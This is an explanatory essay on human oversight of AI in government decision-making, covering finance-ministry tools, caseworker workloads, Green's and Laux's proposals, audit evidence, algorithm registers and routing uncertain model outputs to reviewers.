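According to the OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025), finance ministries mostly use AI to automate tasks and make predictions, and are more cautious about letting it recommend how to divide a budget. The table shows four of these tools and the results the OECD reports. The last column is a suggestion.

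| Tool | Reported result | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil: sorts local governments' spending into standard categories | 8 hours of work instead of 1,000; 97% accuracy | Correct categories for a random sample |
| France: summarises amendments to the budget | 94% of 5,400 amendments in ten minutes; 5–10% errors | The full text of the amendment |
| France: predicts which municipalities will have financial difficulties | Identified about 40% of 2,500; the older algorithm had missed 17% of these | The municipality's later accounts |
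| Sweden: forecasts economic output and shows how much each variable contributes | More accurate than official forecasts before the pandemic | The actual figures, once known |

An error rate of 5–10% means roughly 250 to 500 faulty summaries, and an official can't tell which ones they are without reading the amendments. The French warning system newly identified about 170 municipalities, but the reported results don't show how many were actually in trouble. A false alarm from this system is less serious than a false fraud flag because the tax agency responds with advice.

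The OECD describes who uses these tools in more detail than how anyone checks them. *AI in public financial management*, a chapter of a 2025 OECD report, advises that specialists should judge outputs critically, and that they need both financial expertise and a basic understanding of AI. It also warns that the models with the best forecasts are often the hardest to explain. Sweden's tool is meant to solve this by showing each variable's influence over time. A forecaster might notice, for example, that the forecast relies heavily on exports just as a large factory is closing.

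Neither OECD paper reports a study that measured whether a human check or an explanation improved a budget decision. The working paper describes public assessments of AI's impact in this field as often anecdotal, because ministries do not collect the evidence or do not publish it. Such a study could still exist, since the working paper draws on documents, meetings and conversations with finance ministries, not on a systematic search.

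Other research on public finance has similar limits. *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Accountability and Governance in the Public Sector* (Aldemir and Uçma Uysal, 2025) is a qualitative case study of Estonia, Singapore and Finland, chosen because they are known for innovative uses of AI. It concludes that AI significantly improves efficiency, transparency and decision-making, but it can't show what an average ministry would gain or what human reviewers contribute.

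*Yapay Zekâ Destekli Denetimin Kamu Harcamalarındaki Rolü* (2025), a Turkish article on AI-supported auditing of public spending, examines the Turkish Court of Accounts' findings for 2022–2023 and identifies errors that AI tools could address, including irregular procurement and faulty financial reports. This is a sensible way to choose where to try AI, but finding an error among thousands of correct payments is harder than spotting one that auditors have already described. An audit office could test a tool by running it on the accounts before its auditors start, then counting how many of the auditors' findings the tool had flagged and how many of its flags were false.

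### Checking a revenue forecast

Budget offices have one advantage over courts and fraud teams, because a finance ministry eventually learns how much tax it collected. It can therefore compare the AI forecast, the official's adjusted forecast and the outcome. Here is an invented example in millions of euros:

| Year | AI forecast | After the official's adjustment | Actual revenue | AI error | Official's error |
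|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 103 | 101 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | 104 | 106 | 103 | +1 | +3 |
| 3 | 107 | 103 | 102 | +5 | +1 |
| 4 | 105 | 108 | 106 | −1 | +2 |
| 5 | 110 | 112 | 109 | +1 | +3 |
| 6 | 113 | 108 | 107 | +6 | +1 |

The official's adjustments reduce the forecast's average absolute error from 2.5 million to 2 million. But the adjusted forecast is too high every year, which could lead the government to plan spending it cannot afford.

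In years 3 and 6, the official lowered the forecast because of tax cuts that were missing from the model's data, and both changes made it much more accurate. In the other four years, the official raised the forecast and made it worse each time. If the official had adjusted only for the tax cuts, the average error would have been 1 million.

For this to work, the ministry has to save the AI forecast before anyone changes it and record the reason for each adjustment. It also has to account for policies adopted after the forecast. If the government cuts taxes because of an optimistic forecast, revenue will fall short of it even if it would have been right under the old rates.

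Six years are too few to rule out luck. A ministry that forecasts 20 taxes every month would collect 240 comparisons in a year, although they would not be fully independent, because a recession affects many taxes at once. The ministry could also test explanations by showing forecasters the influence of each variable for a randomly chosen half of the forecasts.

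## What makes oversight effective?

Researchers propose two main ways to make oversight effective. One is to give reviewers enough time, information and authority to reject bad advice. The other is to require institutions to show that a system and its human review work before using them. Both are plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from arguments, small studies and case studies, which rarely measure whether officials make fewer wrong decisions.

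### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the person can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an objection that nobody considers.
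- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention and a clear head.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected.

The first three conditions make someone morally responsible for the result. The fourth is necessary because a responsible person can still do harm. For example, a racist who oversees a university admissions system could override it to discriminate against applicants of colour.

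These conditions are hard to check. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" power and knowledge but deliberately don't specify how much is sufficient, because that depends on the context. In practice, an agency can only find out whether its reviewers know enough by testing whether they catch mistakes.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, turn the conditions for effective oversight into a framework for judging whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. They divide monitoring into three parts. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A failure in each part needs a different remedy. If a fraud model uses an outdated income figure, for example, the new payslip may be missing from the file, it may be overlooked on page 40, or the caseworker may see it without realising that the date matters.

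In this framework, intervention requires that the overseer be able to act and that the action be feasible given its effort, cost and urgency.

The framework also assigns oversight to several groups. A caseworker corrects single decisions in real time. Developers look for patterns across many cases and can retrain the model or change how people use it. Compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. A caseworker who notices that a model treats every change of address as suspicious cannot fix the model but can report the problem to the developers.

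Gaube and colleagues tried out a template based on the framework in four areas: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they used it to find that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This suggests the template helps organisations find gaps in the design of their oversight, but the exercise did not measure whether it prevents harm.

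### A caseworker with 40 claims a day

Suppose, using invented figures, that a caseworker has 420 minutes a day to handle 40 claims. Reading each file takes 9 minutes, which leaves an hour. Accepting the system's advice takes no extra time, but overriding it takes another 15 minutes because the caseworker has to write a report, so there is time for only four overrides. If the advice is wrong in six of the 40 claims, a caseworker who spots all six can still correct only four without missing the quota.

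With T minutes, n claims, r minutes to read each file and w extra minutes per override, the limit is

(T − n × r) / w

The agency could make time for six overrides by cutting the quota to 36 claims or shortening the report so that it takes 10 minutes.

A quota can undermine all four conditions:

| Condition | What the quota may do | What the agency could change |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Leaves no time to complete an override | Lower the quota or simplify overrides |
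| Epistemic access | Leads the caseworker to read the summary and skip the file | Show conflicting evidence next to the advice |
| Self-control | Tires the caseworker before the last claims | Add breaks and vary the work |
| Fitting intentions | Rewards speed more than correct decisions | Check the accuracy of a sample of decisions |

Reports on overrides help auditors, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people may avoid overriding a system if they have to justify doing so afterwards. An agency could reduce this problem by asking for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the system's advice.

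### Twelve mistaken assumptions

TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight. The paper comes from the technology unit of the European Data Protection Supervisor but is not a statement of the Supervisor's policy. Two of the assumptions are about technology, such as the belief that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person. Seven are about how people and systems interact, such as the belief that a person with formal authority to override a system can do so in practice. The last three are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have appropriate intentions.

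The paper adds that staff at Poland's employment service, who rarely overrode the profiling system, had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on overrides. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. These conditions make it more likely that the staff's power to override the system was mainly a formality, as Putri and Syahrina concluded.

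TechDispatch illustrates its assumptions with examples but does not measure how common the problems are. Several examples involve aircraft or self-driving cars, where an overseer may have only seconds to react. Caseworkers usually have more time, unless they have a demanding quota. The paper also calls it a mistake to assume that explanations improve oversight, then recommends explainable decisions. These positions are compatible if explanations sometimes help, but an agency would have to test whether they do in its own office.

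### Training and design

Training seems to work better when people experience a system's failures instead of only hearing about them. TechDispatch cites research in which such exposure reduced automation bias. In other studies, the bias persisted after training, even when people were explicitly told to verify the system's output. Training may therefore help reviewers miss fewer mistakes, but an agency shouldn't count on it to ensure that they catch them all.

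Two studies of overseers' work illustrate how little is known about designing it better. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. If caseworkers react similarly, those who can only approve the system's output may feel less responsible for it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops in which participants helped to design oversight work, recommends stimulating tasks, autonomy, opportunities to develop mastery and a role that feels meaningful. These are sensible aims for any job. Neither study shows that a meaningful choice or a better-designed job helps overseers catch more mistakes.

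A benefits agency could adapt a method from airport security, where software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times and staff immediately learn whether they spotted them. The agency could similarly insert old claims with known errors into caseworkers' queues. This would measure caseworkers' performance and give them prompt feedback, which they rarely get on real claims. If they caught 140 of 200 inserted errors, their estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 76%. The test claims would take time, so the agency would have to lower caseworkers' quotas accordingly.

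Another option is to have two people assess each case independently. If each misses 30% of wrong advice and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. But they may miss the same errors because they read the same misleading summary. The agency would also need twice as many reviews, so without more staff, reviewers would have half as much time per case.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

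Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem. Agencies often buy a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask those staff to judge its predictions. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 laws or bills, and found three approaches to oversight.

| Approach | Documents | Green's main objection |
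|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often follow bad advice and reject good advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | None of the documents defines it, and its usual components don't reliably improve decisions |

Green sees two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies require. Second, by offering a safeguard that may not work, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and shift blame from the people who chose them to the people who use them.

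In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the system blamed its operators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. To use it safely, officers would have had to reject about 24 of every 25 matches.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing because judges keep their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that is never allowed to change a sentence, and that if scores are allowed to change sentences, the court needs to know whether they change them for the better.

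His first point is too strong as a general claim. Child welfare staff in Pennsylvania were less likely to follow wrong scores, and Dane County's commissioners imposed less unnecessary cash bail than the PSA's recommendations would have. Green mentions the Pennsylvania result but gives more weight to studies in which people did badly. Still, reviewers' performance varies so much that an agency cannot assume they will succeed, which is enough to support his proposal.

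### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes that agencies justify both an AI system and its human oversight before using the system. They would first rule out unacceptable uses, which he thinks include police facial recognition. For other uses, he recommends considering how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Little need for discretion | Much need for discretion |
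|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with an algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with an algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

A fixed-rule program that calculates a benefit from verified income might belong in the bottom left. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment belongs on the right.

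An agency that wants people to work with an algorithm has to show that the collaboration improves decisions. Green suggests quick experiments with laypeople, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how officials use it, including whether overrides differ by race.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. City departments must report on the technology's purpose, effects and rules, and the city council discusses the report in public before voting.

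The proposal would put the burden of proof on the agency, which is better placed to run tests than the people affected. But a good test can require thousands of decisions. Suppose review reduces the share of wrong decisions from 10% to 8%. An agency would need about 3,200 decisions with review and 3,200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard. It would need more if only a few caseworkers took part, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. A small council could not do this alone for every system, so councils with similar systems would have to share their tests.

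### Designing for distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also looks to institutions but includes the people who check the reviewers. He distinguishes first-degree overseers, such as caseworkers, who influence the original decision, from second-degree overseers, such as auditors, who correct decisions afterwards. Both may lack competence or have the wrong incentives.

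His solution comes from democratic theory. Democracies earn trust partly by assuming that people in power may fail, and so they hold elections and let courts review decisions. Laux derives six principles from this idea, which TechDispatch explains roughly as follows:

1. **Justification:** an organisation reports why it needs a system and what it expects from it.
2. **Periodical mandates:** auditors and other overseers serve limited terms, so that they don't become too close to those they check.
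3. **Collective decisions:** several people or bodies take part in oversight, which can reduce the influence of one person's bias.
4. **Limited competence of institutions:** each body has a narrow remit, so that none can control everything.
5. **Justiciability and accountability:** people can challenge decisions in court.
6. **Transparency:** organisations disclose how oversight works and the results of any tests.

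Laux's principles can conflict with effective oversight in practice. An auditor whose term ends after two years may leave just after learning how the system fails, and responsibility can become unclear when several bodies share it. Laux presents them as general guidance and acknowledges that they would not remove all risks. The principles' effect would depend on how an agency applies them.

### What an approval process cannot foresee

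A council that approves a benefits system cannot know that a claimant will later miss a deadline because she is in hospital. Someone with the power and information to make an exception still has to consider her case. The Pennsylvania caseworkers seem to have improved on their tool's scores partly by using facts the tool lacked. Green accepts this role for people, since his table leaves decisions that need much discretion mainly to them.

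Institutions can also fail in the ways that individual reviewers are criticised for. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. Australia's government went ahead with Robodebt despite an early warning that the scheme needed new legislation.

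Approving a system can create a false sense of security, just as having a reviewer can. If a council approves a system after one good test, officials may keep trusting it after the claimants or the law have changed. Laux's idea of limited terms for overseers could help if it were applied to systems too. The approval would expire unless the agency supplied new results.

### When audits and training became paperwork

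Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025) examined what happened when public bodies tried measures of this kind. Their Delft University of Technology review, *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, is a realist synthesis, a method for explaining why the same measure succeeds in one setting and fails in another. They found 1,301 records in one database, read 89 studies in full and kept 21, including the article by Kuziemski and Misuraca that also appears in four of the broad reviews.

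The 21 studies describe 75 measures, from audits to technical changes. (The breakdown in the review's summary adds up to 74 because it counts one fewer internal measure than the detailed results.) The most common intended results were greater transparency (26 instances) and accountability (14). The most common unintended results were accountability failures (28) and unfairness (17). For example, an agency might publish how its model works without making anyone responsible for correcting it.

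These figures count how often a result appeared in the studies, not how large it was, and one measure could have several results. They therefore don't show that audits or training usually do more harm than good. The comparison between settings is more informative:

| Measure | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Where regulation was clear and the organisation could act on the findings | In a fragmented organisation, where they informed outsiders but did not secure accountability |
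| Impact assessments | During design, when they improved transparency and privacy | During implementation, when staff put documentation before action |
| Training | Where it helped staff interpret the system's output and roles were clear | Where it made staff rely more on AI and weakened oversight |
| Ethics boards and similar bodies | Where people from different fields could influence the system | Where they started too late or lacked authority |

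Suppose an audit finds that a fraud model wrongly flags part-time workers twice as often as other claimants. The audit can protect people if a named manager has to correct this by June or switch off the model, but an agency that only has to file the report can comply without changing anything.

The mixed results for training fit the earlier experiment on identifying aircraft, in which people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much. Training may make staff more confident in a system without teaching them where it fails.

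The synthesis also raises doubts about public participation, the second stage of Green's proposal. In Finland, suggestions from design workshops influenced an AI service. Elsewhere, technically confident participants dominated, or nobody turned the suggestions into decisions. A council that can reject a system has more power than a workshop, but its members may still depend on the agency's experts to understand the system.

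Gagua and colleagues conclude that measures work when organisations make them part of their structures, roles and routines. This is plausible, but they often had to infer why a measure had worked because the original studies did not report the reason. An audit is also easy to describe as well integrated after it has succeeded. Researchers could test the conclusion more rigorously by recording in advance whether an audit has a deadline, a responsible manager and a budget, then checking whether the agency corrects the problems the audit reveals.

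### What algorithm registers disclose

An algorithm register is a public list of the systems that authorities use. The United Kingdom publishes such records, including the DWP's record of its advances model. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) analysed 37 British and EU documents, including guidance on these records. An authority should name the role responsible for a system and describe how people can have its decisions reviewed or, where relevant, challenge them. But it may leave out the model's specification for some ready-made products it buys. Authorities can also withhold detail, as the DWP did.

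A charity or journalist can use a register to find out that a system exists and whom to ask about it. Registers would be more useful for judging oversight if each record also gave the share of wrong decisions before and after human review. Laux's transparency principle supports publishing such test results.

Yorke studied what the documents require, but not whether people use the records or whether authorities improve their systems as a result. The closest evidence in the Delft synthesis comes from two studies of public bodies that opened their data. Opening the data improved transparency and trust where people already trusted the authorities and worked openly with them. But in one of the studies, sharing data with private companies made it unclear who was responsible for decisions based on AI. A register could avoid that problem by naming the authority responsible for each decision.

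Some British guidance now goes further than the policies Green criticised. It recommends, but does not require, testing whether users without technical training can spot false statements and bias in a system's output.

### Which cases reach the reviewer?

Reviewers can correct mistakes only in the cases they are sent. Some British guidance describes sending a system's uncertain outputs to trained reviewers, and Yorke tested how well one such rule would work. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight versions of the instructions and output format, treating the topics chosen by human coders as the right answers.

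All eight versions were about equally accurate, between 68.2% and 70.3%. The rule sent an answer to a reviewer if the model's score for it was below 0.99, which applied to between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the version. The table compares two versions, and its last row is derived from the other figures.

| | Default version | Version with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69.6% | 68.5% |
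| Answers sent for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Correct answers among the rest | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Share of all errors sent for review | About 65% | At most 3% |

A perfect reviewer could therefore correct about two thirds of the errors in the default version but almost none in the other. An agency that measured only overall accuracy would not notice the difference.

The experiment included no reviewers and tested one older model on one task. When the model reasoned before answering, the software sometimes read the scores before the model had reached its final answer, so those scores may be misleading. The result does not show that step-by-step reasoning makes models overconfident, but a public office could make the same mistake of reading scores too early.

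Another rule would be to send a case for review whenever different versions disagree. All eight versions agreed on 908 of the 1,199 questions with complete results, but 191 of these shared answers differed from the human coders' choice. By this measure, reviewing the other 291 questions would catch only about half of the default version's errors. (Some questions fit more than one topic, so the human coders may not always be right either.)

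A more reliable method might be to have the system propose a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this improved accuracy on some tasks. But the probability is an average over similar cases, so the method could still miss many errors affecting a small group.

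Whatever rule an agency uses to select cases for review, it can also check a random sample of the rest. In the version with step-by-step reasoning, a sample of 100 unreviewed answers would have contained about 31 errors, enough to reveal the problem immediately. TechDispatch warns that sampling usually finds mistakes only after a decision has taken effect and does not protect people outside the sample. The agency would therefore have to correct the errors in the sample and also use the results to change the rule and recheck earlier cases.
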